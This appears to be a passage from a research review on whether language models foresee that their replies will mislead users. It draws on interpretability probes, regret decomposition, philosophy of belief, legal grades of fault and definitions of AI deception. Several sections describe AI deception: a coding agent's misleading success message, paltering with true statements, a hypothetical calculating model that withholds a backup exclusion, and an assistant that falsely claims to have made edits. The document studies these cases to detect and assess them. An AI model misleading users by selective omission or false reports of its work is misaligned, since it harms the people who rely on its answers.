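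To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, where the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the last token's activations from this run into the run on Bob and Carla's story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied activations must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in Bob and Carla's story.

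Another edit changed what a character could know. Some stories state whether one character can see what the other does. If Carla can't see Bob, the correct answer to what she believes about his drink is "unknown". When the researchers copied in activations from a version of the story where she could see him, the model named the drink.

These edits are much more precise than those of Zhu and colleagues, but they changed only the model's reports of what characters believe. Prakash and colleagues did not ask what Carla would do, and the model had no decision of its own to make. They also used only cases the model already answered correctly. In their main stories, an uninformed character is usually ignorant rather than mistaken, although they found signs of the same mechanism in a benchmark with false beliefs.

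The mechanism suggests why the wording of a question might matter so much. The model stores the pieces while it reads the story, before the question appears, and retrieves them when the question triggers a lookup. A question about what Mary knows may trigger that lookup when a question about what she will do does not. This would fit the effect of hints on SimpleToM, but it is speculation until someone traces how the model processes both kinds of question about the same stories.

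### Models of the actual user

A chatbot also infers things about its user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) probed three open models for the user's age, gender, race and socio-economic status. They trained the probes on introductions such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and accuracy reached 100% in every model. Baseline accuracy is also extremely high here, because the introduction states the answer.

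After six more exchanges on neutral topics, the probes could still read the user's details from Llama 3.1 8B more than 90% of the time, but accuracy for age fell to 67% in OLMo 2 7B. Some models retained the information but didn't state it when the user asked. A model can therefore have inferred more than its answers to direct questions show, especially about sensitive subjects.

Stereotypes could also override what the user had said. When a man talked about clothing design, Gemma 2 9B treated him as a woman. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the probe's weights to steer the models back towards the user's stated identity and reported that this countered the stereotype.

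A probe's perfect score on stated facts is weak evidence that it can read what a model infers from ordinary conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on such explicit statements. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what models had inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on those inferences scored 0.70 to 0.72. Garg also revisited four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the input text alone largely explains some of their results.

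Nor do probe scores show whether the inferences affect replies, a limitation that *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. Holmov and colleagues built their method around this problem. They used two copies of the same model. The first reads a conversation, and a matrix *A* compresses its activations *h* into 128 numbers. The second copy sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. A matrix *B* adds the compressed information to its activations *h*₂:

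*v* = *A* *h*

*h*₂′ = *h*₂ + *B* *v*

Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the second copy's answers match those the model gives after reading the conversation.

Probes read the user's attributes almost as well from the 128 numbers as from the full activations, but edits through the 128 numbers were much more effective at changing the model's answers about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed 78% of answers to the intended one, compared with 21% for edits of the same size to the raw activations and 13% for random edits.

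The 78% may overstate how much the model normally relies on this information. Training optimized *A* and *B* to produce particular answers to such questions, so it could have found a mechanism that changes answers effectively but that the model doesn't use on its own. The edits also changed answers about the user's other attributes 37% of the time.

Effects outside the multiple-choice questions are better evidence. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which an edit changed the protagonist of a story or the film that the model recommended. Changing the model's view of the user's intentions also affected how often it refused the same harmful requests, while changing the user's apparent gender had little more effect than a random edit.

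Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, test replies more directly by looking for "revealed beliefs", which are assumptions that show in what the model writes. For example, a model that sends the user to a license office in Tokyo has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They also train a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the first model's activations. One version of the decoder reads a single middle layer and another reads every layer.

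The all-layer and single-layer decoders were about equally good at reading the user's attributes. Choi and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and had the original model write a short biography of the user. The biography usually changed to match when they used the all-layer decoder, but often didn't when they used the single-layer decoder. Someone who checked only the decoder's answer would have concluded that the model's belief about the user had changed.

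These studies show that a model's representation of its user can affect its replies, but they test broad attributes such as gender, country, income and intent. A programmer's belief that a package is missing is much more specific and may last for only one conversation.

### Splitting regret in a grid world

When an agent makes many decisions, researchers can also measure how well its actions fit the information in its activations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues did this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). The agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid, where it must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its beliefs are about facts of the grid, such as where it is and whether it has the key. The task involves no other people.

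Probes estimate the probability that the model assigns to each possible state *s* of the game. The researchers also estimate how much the agent values each state, by finding values that would best explain the moves it makes. Let *V*(*s*, *a*) be the value of the state that action *a* leads to from *s*, and let E be the average over states, weighted by the probabilities from the probes. The regret of the chosen action is

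regret = E[max over *a* of *V*(*s*, *a*)] − E[*V*(*s*, chosen)]

It is the sum of two parts:

belief-action gap = max over *a* of E[*V*(*s*, *a*)] − E[*V*(*s*, chosen)]

value of better information = E[max over *a* of *V*(*s*, *a*)] − max over *a* of E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]

For example, suppose the probes assign probability 0.7 to the agent being in one cell and 0.3 to it being in another. Moving right gives a reward of 1 in the first cell and 0 in the second, and moving up does the reverse. Moving right is the best choice, with an average reward of 0.7. An agent that knew its position could always get 1, so better information would add 0.3 on average. If the agent moves up, its average reward is only 0.3, so the belief-action gap is 0.4 and the total regret is 0.7.

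Goel and colleagues used the same name for a different measure in their Overcooked study.

Okcu and colleagues measured both parts in 3,194 decisions, first when the model had to move immediately and then after it had reasoned in writing.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
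| Exact location read correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Location read to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The two location rows come from states that the probes had not seen in training. Reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. Regret fell less than the gap did because better information became more valuable.

The size of the improvement may be misleading. The researchers estimated the agent's values from its own moves, separately before and after reasoning. The estimates predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and 45.2% afterwards. Moves tend to look more consistent with values that predict them better, so some of the fall in the gap may come from the better fit. An agent that consistently preferred bad moves could also have a small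 gap, because its values are estimated from those moves.

The model may still have had access to the agent's location even though the probes could read it less accurately after reasoning. The prompt showed the whole grid, including the agent's position, throughout, and the probes after reasoning read only the last three tokens before the move. The lookback study shows that a model can leave information at an earlier token and retrieve it when needed.

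The model's direct reports give some separate evidence that its beliefs may not guide its moves. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate request, that the way was blocked. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, the model's preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of its six reports about the current state became right or wrong at the same point in only 14 of those changes. Most changes in the preferred move therefore had some cause other than a corrected belief about the grid.

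### What the edits changed in the grid world

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the agent's moves by inserting reasoning from one decision into another where the agent had moved differently. The model then gave the move that went with the inserted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

Adding one sentence could change the model's move. When the sentence said that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time its probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

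Activation edits had much less effect. The researchers edited up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where they could read how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, no better than a random edit. Replacing all of those tokens' activations with activations from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

This contrast doesn't show that the agent ignored its beliefs about the grid. The activation edits targeted the choice of move at a place that revealed decisiveness, and did not change the model's estimate of its location. The inserted sentence also recommended a move rather than correcting a belief. Okcu and colleagues note that their failed edits don't prove the information was unused.

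### From locations to users' beliefs

The division of regret can also apply to an agent's uncertainty about users. When the programmer asks an agent to reinstall a package, the agent may be unsure whether the programmer thinks the package is missing or knows about the environments and has another reason to reinstall it. The agent shows a belief-action gap if it gives a reply that suits neither case well even though its own estimate favors a better one. If the best reply depends heavily on which case is true, better information is valuable and the agent should probably ask.

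The numbers from the grid do not apply to conversations with users. In the grid, the researchers know the true state, the agent can read its position from the prompt, and each of the four moves has one certain result. A user's belief is hidden, so a chatbot usually has to infer it. The possible replies are practically endless, and the same reply can enlighten one user and confuse another. The value of each outcome is also much harder to determine, since a correction may help the user but annoy them.

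A probe for a user's mistaken belief would also need better controls than a probe for location. If all the mistaken users, and no others, asked for a reinstallation, the probe could succeed by detecting the request. Researchers would need conversations with the same error message and request in which only some users were mistaken. They would then have to edit the model's representation of the belief and check whether the help it gave changed, because a change in its answer about the user would not show that the representation affected that help.

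## What it means to say that a model foresaw a misunderstanding

Suppose the coding agent reinstalls the package, as the programmer asked, and replies, "The package is now installed." This is true, but the script still runs in the wrong environment. The programmer assumes the script now works and tells a colleague it is ready. When an investigator later shows the model this exchange and asks what the programmer probably concluded from the reply, the model answers correctly.

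A model foresaw a misunderstanding only if it predicted the misunderstanding while producing its response. A correct answer given afterwards doesn't show that this happened, so the investigator can't conclude from that answer alone that the model foresaw the misunderstanding and misled the programmer anyway.

### Four claims about the same reply

"The model foresaw it" can stand for any of four claims.

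| Claim | What it means in the programmer's case |
|---|---|
| Ability | If someone asked, the model would predict that the programmer will think the script works |
| Information | While the model wrote the reply, its activations contained this prediction in a form that a probe could read |
| Prediction | The model actually made the prediction while writing the reply |
| Influence | The prediction affected what the model wrote |

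Strictly speaking, only the prediction claim is about foresight. If a prediction influenced the model's reply, the model must have made that prediction. If the model made a prediction, the activations or the text written so far must have contained it, although a particular probe may fail to find it. The reverse inferences are unsafe because, for example, a model may predict a misunderstanding without using that prediction in its reply.

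A model that was able to predict the misunderstanding may not have done so. The investigator's question draws attention to what the programmer concluded, which the original request did not, and hints of this kind greatly improved models' answers on SimpleToM. The question also includes the finished reply, which did not exist when the model began to write, so predicting the misunderstanding was harder than recognizing it afterwards.

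A model may have predicted a misunderstanding even if it answers wrongly when an investigator asks about it. Neplenbroek and colleagues probed models and found that some kept details about a user in their activations but didn't state them when the user asked.

A model's activations can contain the information needed to predict a misunderstanding even if the model hasn't predicted it. They may represent only that the environment is wrong, that the programmer wants to run the script, and that the reply mentions only the installation. A powerful probe, trained on examples that researchers have labeled, could combine these facts into "the programmer will misunderstand" even if the model never combined them.

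A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the prediction. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that seemed to detect whether a model treated a statement as true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but adding sentences containing "not" reduced their accuracy to between 40% and 60%. A probe for misunderstandings might similarly detect short replies or inexperienced users instead.

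Even an edit that changes the reply can mislead. If the probe relies on signs that the programmer is a beginner, an edit along its direction might make the model write more simply. That would show that the reply depends on the programmer's experience, but not that it depends on a predicted misunderstanding.

### A missing prediction and a disregarded one

An agent can also predict a misunderstanding without the prediction influencing its reply. When it writes "The package is now installed", it may never have considered what the programmer will conclude, or it may have predicted the misunderstanding and written the same sentence anyway. Showing that no prediction affected the reply therefore rules out influence, but the agent may still have foreseen the misunderstanding.

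A prediction can fail to change a reply because the model never uses it to choose its words, or because something else outweighs it, such as the developer's instruction to report only completed actions. A prediction can also influence a reply in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose the agent leaves out a warning both because the developer wants one-line replies and because it predicts that a satisfied programmer will stop asking questions. If either reason is enough on its own, removing one leaves the reply unchanged.

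A model's written reasoning occasionally suggests whether it failed to infer a mental state or inferred it and then disregarded it. GPT-4o seems to have missed the inference in the example of the snake in the toolbox, because its reasoning never reached the conclusion that the neighbor was unaware. The role-playing model seems to have disregarded what its character didn't know, because the character said they couldn't understand a conversation and then repeated part of it in the same reply. Most measurements of the report-use gap use separate requests and are compatible with both explanations.

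The same problem arises with people. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater would normally warn others. But a skater who can't see them because of the sun's glare, or who would enjoy watching them fall through, says nothing and still believes that the ice is thin. Silence is therefore evidence against the belief only if nothing else explains it.

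### Professing one belief and acting on another

Schwitzgebel's main subject is people who sincerely say one thing and act as if the opposite were true. In one of his examples, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and realizes at once that he needs another route. But on each of the next two mornings he drives towards the bridge as usual. In another, Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white one does.

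Philosophers disagree about what such people believe. The table applies their views to Ben and to a model that correctly reports a likely misunderstanding when asked but writes its replies as if none would occur.

| View | What Ben believes as he drives | What the model believes |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment decides (Zimmerman, Gendler) | The bridge is closed | The user will misunderstand |
| Behavior decides (Hunter) | The bridge is open | The user will understand |
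| Belief shifts with context (Rowbottom) | He is much less confident that it is closed than when he read the email | Its degree of belief depends on the prompt |
| Both beliefs at once (Gertler) | It is closed, and it is open | The user will misunderstand, and the user will understand |
| In between (Schwitzgebel) | There is no simple answer | There is no simple answer |

The view that judgment decides what a person believes is a form of intellectualism. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, explains that the view is appealing because beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and perhaps only speech and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to express them. Tamar Gendler adds that beliefs respond to evidence, while automatic reactions, which she calls "aliefs", change with habit. Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. For example, someone who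 starts parking in a new lot may immediately begin walking there after work without thinking about it.

Intellectualism is especially hard to apply to a language model. Ben's email and his driving are different kinds of activity, but a model's belief report to the investigator and its reply to the programmer are both text that the same network produces. An intellectualist would need a reason to treat the report as the model's judgment and the reply as mere habit.

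The shifting view suits models better. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, holds that a person's confidence may be highly sensitive to context. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to describe someone's general attitude, such as what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about it. This objection is weaker for a model, which computes nothing between prompts, although its fixed weights still determine how it would respond to each one.

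Schwitzgebel also points out that Juliet can sincerely judge that the races are equal at the same moment she undervalues a black student's essay. A shift from one belief to another can't explain that, and it can't easily explain why a model contradicts itself within a single reply.

Schwitzgebel proposes describing the pattern in detail instead of answering yes or no. He compares it to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. Whether the owner should call it stable depends on who wants to borrow it and why. Similarly, a developer could say that a model recognizes likely misunderstandings when asked or given a hint, but often writes without taking them into account. His later paper, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, defends this approach on the practical grounds that we should care most about how someone acts in and reacts to the world, which is probably also what matters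 most to a programmer who relies on the agent.

None of these theories settles whether the model foresaw this misunderstanding. Schwitzgebel uses "belief" to mean a standing condition that people keep even while asleep, whereas foresight happens at a particular time. Even if Ben believes throughout the drive that the bridge is closed, he doesn't foresee when he sets off that he will have to turn around. A model might likewise hold the general belief that bare success messages mislead people without predicting that the one it is writing will do so.

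### Standards for a belief inside the model

Schwitzgebel starts from what people do. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that behavior is a poor guide for language models, because the models have limited ways of acting and no clear preferences. Since researchers can inspect and edit a model's activations, they look instead for an internal representation that marks statements as true or false. They propose four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

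- Accuracy: it is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a statement.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model tends to rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

These standards concern what a model represents as true in general, but they can extend to predictions about users. For example, a representation of "the programmer will think the script works" should usually be correct, and it should conflict with a representation of "the programmer will see that the script still fails". The method used to read that representation should also work for a cook who misunderstands a recipe.

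Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by editing its activations. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone wants the cheaper of two record players, which cost $50 and $75. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false" and the model then recommends the $75 player as cheaper, it was probably using that representation.

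It is harder to tell whether a model is using a prediction when nobody knows what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both liars and people who tell the truth, but lead them to behave differently. An agent would use its prediction to add a warning about the environment if it wanted to help the programmer, or to leave the warning out if it wanted to deceive the programmer.

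The word "tend" also matters for a model with a report-use gap. A representation that never guides what the model writes fails the standard of use, and Herrmann and Levinstein would see little point in calling it a belief. But a representation that guides most replies can still count as a belief even if it did not affect this one, so a single unaffected reply isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

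### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law has long distinguished people who aim at a harm from those who only foresee it and those who should have foreseen it. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state laws, defines four grades of fault. The table applies them to a human technician who sends the programmer the same message as the agent does.

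| Grade | State of mind about the result | The technician |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to cause it | Wants the programmer to think the script works, so that the support ticket can be closed |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is practically certain | Has no such aim, but is practically certain that the programmer will think so |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Realizes that the programmer may well think so, and sends the message anyway |
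| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Never thinks about it, although a reasonable technician would |

For recklessness and negligence, the code also requires conduct that falls grossly short of what people can expect in that situation.

Intention and foresight can each occur without the other. A technician who hopes to fool a skeptical programmer acts with purpose even if success is unlikely. A technician who is certain the programmer will be fooled, but doesn't care whether that happens, has knowledge without purpose.

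The four claims about the model correspond only partly to these grades. A disregarded prediction corresponds to knowledge or recklessness, neither of which requires the prediction to have changed the message. Purpose requires more, because the hoped-for misunderstanding must be part of the reason for sending the message. Negligence depends on foreseeability, which means that someone could reasonably have predicted the outcome, whether or not anyone did.

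Knowledge also requires a higher probability than recklessness does. A model that considers a misunderstanding 40% likely has predicted a risk, but it is far from practically certain. An investigator who asks only a yes-or-no question about whether the programmer will misunderstand can't distinguish a predicted risk from practical certainty.

The code applies to people, and its definitions refer to what a person is aware of. People dispute whether a language model is aware of anything, so the grades apply to a model at most by analogy. They apply much more directly to the people who build and sell it.

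### Why the gap weakens the charge against the model

If a model has a report-use gap, its ability to predict, when asked, how users will misread a reply doesn't show that this prediction played any part in writing the reply. This undermines the simplest argument for knowing deception, which is that a model that can predict the misreading must have foreseen it when it wrote the reply.

Bayes' rule shows how little the correct answer may be worth:

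odds of a prediction, given the correct answer = odds before × P(correct answer | prediction) / P(correct answer | no prediction)

Suppose the model answers the investigator correctly 98% of the time when it had predicted the misunderstanding and 95% of the time when it hadn't. A correct answer is then only about 1.03 times as likely if the model had predicted the misunderstanding. An investigator who thought foresight was 50% likely should raise that estimate to only 50.8% after a correct answer.

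This weakens the claim that the model foresaw the misunderstanding but doesn't rule it out, since a model that made the prediction and disregarded it would show the same gap. The investigator would have much stronger evidence, and would not need to rely on a later answer, if the agent had written in its reasoning, before replying, that the programmer would now think the script worked.

### Why the gap does not excuse the developer

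If the model readily answers that programmers will misread a bare success message, the developer could have learned this by asking it before release. The model's correct answer is therefore good evidence that the developer could have foreseen the misunderstanding, even though it is weak evidence about whether the model did.

A developer also has more time and information than a model does during a single reply. The developer can read complaints, test the agent on common mistakes and consult published research on cases where models report a person's mental state correctly but don't use it. It can predict that some users will ask for the wrong repair and take "installed" to mean "fixed", though not that this particular programmer will mislead a colleague.

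A developer that knows about this gap has reason to take more care, because good scores on questions about users' beliefs don't guarantee that the model's replies will take those beliefs into account. If the developer has seen the agent mislead users in this way and releases it unchanged, the developer's state of mind is closer to recklessness than to negligence.

Foreseeability alone does not make the developer liable. Civil courts, which would hear most such disputes, usually ask whether a company took reasonable care. Failing to take reasonable care is a lower bar for liability than the gross failure described in the Model Penal Code. What counts as reasonable depends on how burdensome prevention would be. Warning about every possible misreading would make replies long and important warnings easy to miss, but an agent can check which environment is active with one command.

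### What a definition of deception requires

Francis Ward and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition of deception for AI systems that avoids guesses about inner experience. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives it as three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about the statement, and
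3. S does not believe the statement.

The paper illustrates this with a war game between S and T. Only S can see whether its army is strong or weak. S can defend or retreat, and T does best by attacking only if S retreats. S therefore defends even when its army is weak, and T then wrongly believes that the army is strong.

We can test for intention here by looking at behavior. If T were certain not to attack, S would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak. S therefore bluffs to prevent the attack.

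To apply the test to the coding agent, suppose the programmer would have been satisfied whatever the agent wrote. If the agent would have mentioned the environment in that case, it left the environment out to satisfy the programmer. If it would have written the same sentence anyway, it did not intend the programmer's reaction. An agent that never predicted the misunderstanding would have written the same sentence, and so would one that predicted the misunderstanding but disregarded it.

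The definition can also count a model as deceptive when it made no prediction in the case at hand. Training may have taught the agent to write reassuring messages because satisfied users rated them highly. If how it responds depends on that effect on users' satisfaction, it could meet the behavioral test for intention without considering how this programmer would react.

A report-use gap also complicates the third condition. The definition is based on what an agent does. If an agent told an investigator that the script would still fail, but then carried on with work that needed the script, it might count as believing that the script was fixed, and so as mistaken rather than deceptive.

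### The developers' own rules

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave, which includes being helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. A false impression counts as deception if Claude creates it intentionally, even if Claude uses only true statements or selective framing. Anthropic also expects Claude to share relevant information by default, and this expectation does not depend on Claude's intentions.

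In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) prohibited two kinds of lying by default: making intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Both depend on intention, although "deliberately" could cover an agent that knew what it was leaving out but had no wish to mislead.

The same section also told the model to be forthright about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential", including side effects of its actions. This resembles a negligence standard because it depends on what would matter to a reasonable user, not on what the model had in mind.

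One of OpenAI's examples puts more emphasis on a reply's effect than on the assistant's intent. A developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI classed a reply that gave only the distance in kilometers as a violation because it "misleads the user by not mentioning the conflict". OpenAI did not say in the example that the assistant meant to mislead anyone.

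OpenAI has since replaced this version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, so this standard depends on the model's knowledge. The new version's description of minimizing harm includes the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, so it could cover a harmful misunderstanding that the model never predicted.

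In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a new passage saying that the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, but should not act on a guess about the user's eventual choice as if the user had already chosen. To follow this guidance, a model must make such predictions while it is answering, and a model with a report-use gap may not do so reliably.

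The table gives a reading of how each rule would treat the agent's reply to the programmer.

| Rule | What it turns on | Prediction never made | Prediction made and disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues' definition | Intention, belief and effect | Usually not deception | Usually not deception |
| Anthropic on false impressions | Intention | No breach | Probably no breach |
| OpenAI on withholding information (2025) | Intention, perhaps knowledge | No breach | Possible breach |
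| OpenAI on being forthright (2025) | What a reasonable user would want to know | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI on minimizing harm (2026) | Foreseeable consequences | Possible breach, if harmful | Possible breach, if harmful |

The rules that depend on intention are lenient towards an agent that predicted the misunderstanding and disregarded it, although the Model Penal Code would treat a technician in the same position as acting knowingly or recklessly. A rule based on what a reasonable user would want to know avoids this result, and applying it doesn't require finding out what the model predicted. But it can't distinguish a careless reply from a calculated one, which a developer would need to correct in different ways.

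## Testing whether a misleading answer was given with foresight

In an invented case, a user whose phone is nearly full asks an assistant how often a backup app runs. According to the help page in the assistant's context, the app backs up files daily but excludes photos. The assistant replies that the app backs up files daily, without mentioning photos. The user deletes the photos from the phone and loses them. When an investigator asks about this a week later, the assistant answers that the user probably thought the photos were safe.

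Three kinds of model could have written this reply. An unaware model lacked foresight because it never predicted what the user would think. The other two kinds did predict it. An indifferent model gave the prediction no weight, while a calculating model left the exclusion out so that the user would think the photos were safe.

We can't tell from the reply alone which kind of model wrote it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies language models' disregard for truth, including "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements. In a marketplace task, the estimated harm from paltering to people's decisions rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after training on human feedback. A model unaware that it was misleading people could have learned the same phrases because users rated them highly, though the paper's title suggests indifference to the truth.

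People can also find it hard to agree on whether a reply is misleading at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a study of persuasion by people and language models, judges labeled several features of each conversation and agreed least about which statements were misleading. Their agreement on that label was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. In the backup case, the investigator should at least ask why the user deleted the photos, since someone with a second copy might have deleted them without believing anything false.

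### Why the later answer is weak evidence

The investigator's question mentions the photos and asks what the user thought about them, while the user asked only how often the app runs. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) shows how much such a difference can matter. It gave seven models false statements and either asked directly whether they were true or asked for something to read on the same subject. Most of the models objected to the statements less often when asked for something to read.

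The later answer also comes from a new run, in which the model judges a finished reply instead of writing one. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compared these two tasks. One of its tests used a rule of English that makes "a sun is shining" sound wrong, because there is only one sun. Models recognized violations of the rule almost perfectly, but they often did no better than chance when they had to choose the wording themselves. Models were less consistently better at judging in other tests, and on some material certain models were better at writing than judging.

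If the investigator mentions that the photos are lost, the model can also reason backwards from the loss. *RLHS* (2025) uses this kind of hindsight to train assistants. A person or model evaluates the assistant's advice only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether a product met the buyer's needs. This helps because advice can seem good until its results are known. But an investigator who wants to know what the model predicted has to withhold the outcome.

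The table applies the illustrative rates from the programmer's case (98% correct with foresight and 95% without) to 1,000 conversations like this one, half of them with foresight.

| Illustrative cases | Later answer correct | Later answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With foresight | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Without foresight | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Total | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |

Of the 965 conversations with a correct answer, 490 involved foresight, or 50.8%, the same as before. A wrong answer would be more informative because it would lower the estimate to 10 in 35, or 28.6%, but wrong answers are rare.

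Asking again doesn't solve the problem. To raise the probability of foresight from 50% to 90%, the investigator needs evidence that is nine times as likely with foresight as without it. At these rates, that would take 71 independent correct answers in a row, and one model's repeated answers to the same question are not independent. The investigator needs a test that models without foresight would fail much more often.

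### Predicting what the user will do next

Researchers can give the model the conversation as it stood before the user acted and ask what the user will do next. The question shouldn't mention photos, safety or a mistake. They then repeat the test with a reply that states the exclusion. Suppose the model predicts that the user will delete the originals in 60 of 100 runs with the actual reply, but in only 10 of 100 with the reply that states the exclusion. In that case, the model can predict the effect of the omission without knowing the outcome.

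An even stricter test leaves out the reply and shows only what the user had written. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) tested predictions this way by giving models a user's first message and having them list what the user would look for in a response. The researchers then compared the lists with the expectations users revealed in later messages.

A positive result establishes the first of the four claims about foresight, that the model can make the prediction. It doesn't show that the model made the prediction when it replied, because the test is still a new run with a question about the user. But it is better evidence than the later answer if models without foresight often fail the test. For example, if 80% of models with foresight and 40% of models without it passed, a positive result would raise the estimated probability of foresight from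 50% to 66.7%. An indifferent model would do as well as a calculating one, because the test doesn't examine what the model does with its prediction.

A negative result suggests that the misunderstanding was hard to predict, but it could also mean that the model is bad at simulating a user who lacks information it has. *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on training models to simulate users, describes a real conversation between an assistant and someone learning English. The assistant said it had corrected some missing commas, but its proposed revisions didn't contain those changes. The learner accepted the explanation and continued the conversation. When three frontier models wrote the learner's next message, all of them focused on the inconsistencies. In the backup case, a model with the same tendency might have the user ask whether photos are included, which a misled user wouldn't do.

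*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that its main simulator, a GPT model, mostly objected when it judged the assistant to be wrong, whereas real users objected more when the assistant challenged them. Claude models and a newer GPT model were closer to real users. Researchers should first check a model's predictions on similar conversations in which they know what the user did. If the model fails on those too, its failure in the backup case shows little.

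A program can also estimate the risk of a misreading before anyone sends the message. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, studied messages between language models. For example, one model might take "prioritise urgent cases" to mean the patients with the worst symptoms, while another takes it to mean those who need treatment soonest. They define the risk as

interpretation risk = P(receiver infers the wrong task | message, intended task, context, receiver)

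To measure it, they showed each receiving model a message and asked, in six separate calls with different wording, which of several similar tasks the message described. They also had the receivers carry out the task in a separate run, to distinguish a misread message from one that the receiver understood but couldn't act on.

Some receivers misread messages 4 to 13 times as often as others. Yang and colleagues trained a predictor on these results and used it to guide revisions. The revised messages led to 44% fewer misreadings than the originals and 40% fewer than a generic rewrite. This implies that the generic rewrite prevented only about 7% of misreadings. Most of the improvement came from a change that helped every receiver.

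A developer could apply this method to an assistant's replies, with people as the readers. But a separate program made the predictions in this study, so the program's success doesn't show that the model writing a message predicts how the reader will take it. The study's readers were also models, which may misread different things than people do.

### Changing only what the user knows

Researchers next test the reply itself. They write two versions of the conversation that differ only in what the user has read. In one, the user mentions having read the app's page on timing. In the other, the user mentions having read the page on coverage, which lists the excluded files. The assistant sees both pages in both versions, so its information stays the same. Neither user mentions photos, since the word alone could prompt the assistant to discuss them.

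The table shows what each kind of model would tend to do. It adds a considerate model, which predicts the misunderstanding and tries to prevent it.

| Model | User has read only about timing | User has read about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Doesn't mention the exclusion | Doesn't mention the exclusion |
| Indifferent | Doesn't mention the exclusion | Doesn't mention the exclusion |
| Calculating | Leaves the exclusion out | Has nothing to gain by leaving it out |
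| Considerate | Warns the user | Has less reason to warn |

If the assistant warns uninformed users more often than informed ones, it is usually taking their ignorance into account, so its reply in the backup case looks like a lapse. If it mentions the exclusion mainly to users who already know about it, it is behaving as a calculating model would.

A model's replies vary from run to run, so researchers need many of them. If they collect 100 replies per version and about half contain a warning, a difference of less than 14 percentage points between versions could easily be due to chance.

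Even a large difference might have nothing to do with the user's beliefs. *Pushback in a Haystack* also changed who was asking and where the false statement came from. Models objected less to a statement from a textbook than to the same statement from a friend, and they tended to correct professors less explicitly than students. An assistant might similarly treat a user who has read the coverage page as an expert and give a shorter answer. A useful control is a third user who has read an equally technical page about something else, such as encryption. If the assistant treats this user like the one who has read about coverage, it is probably responding to apparent expertise.

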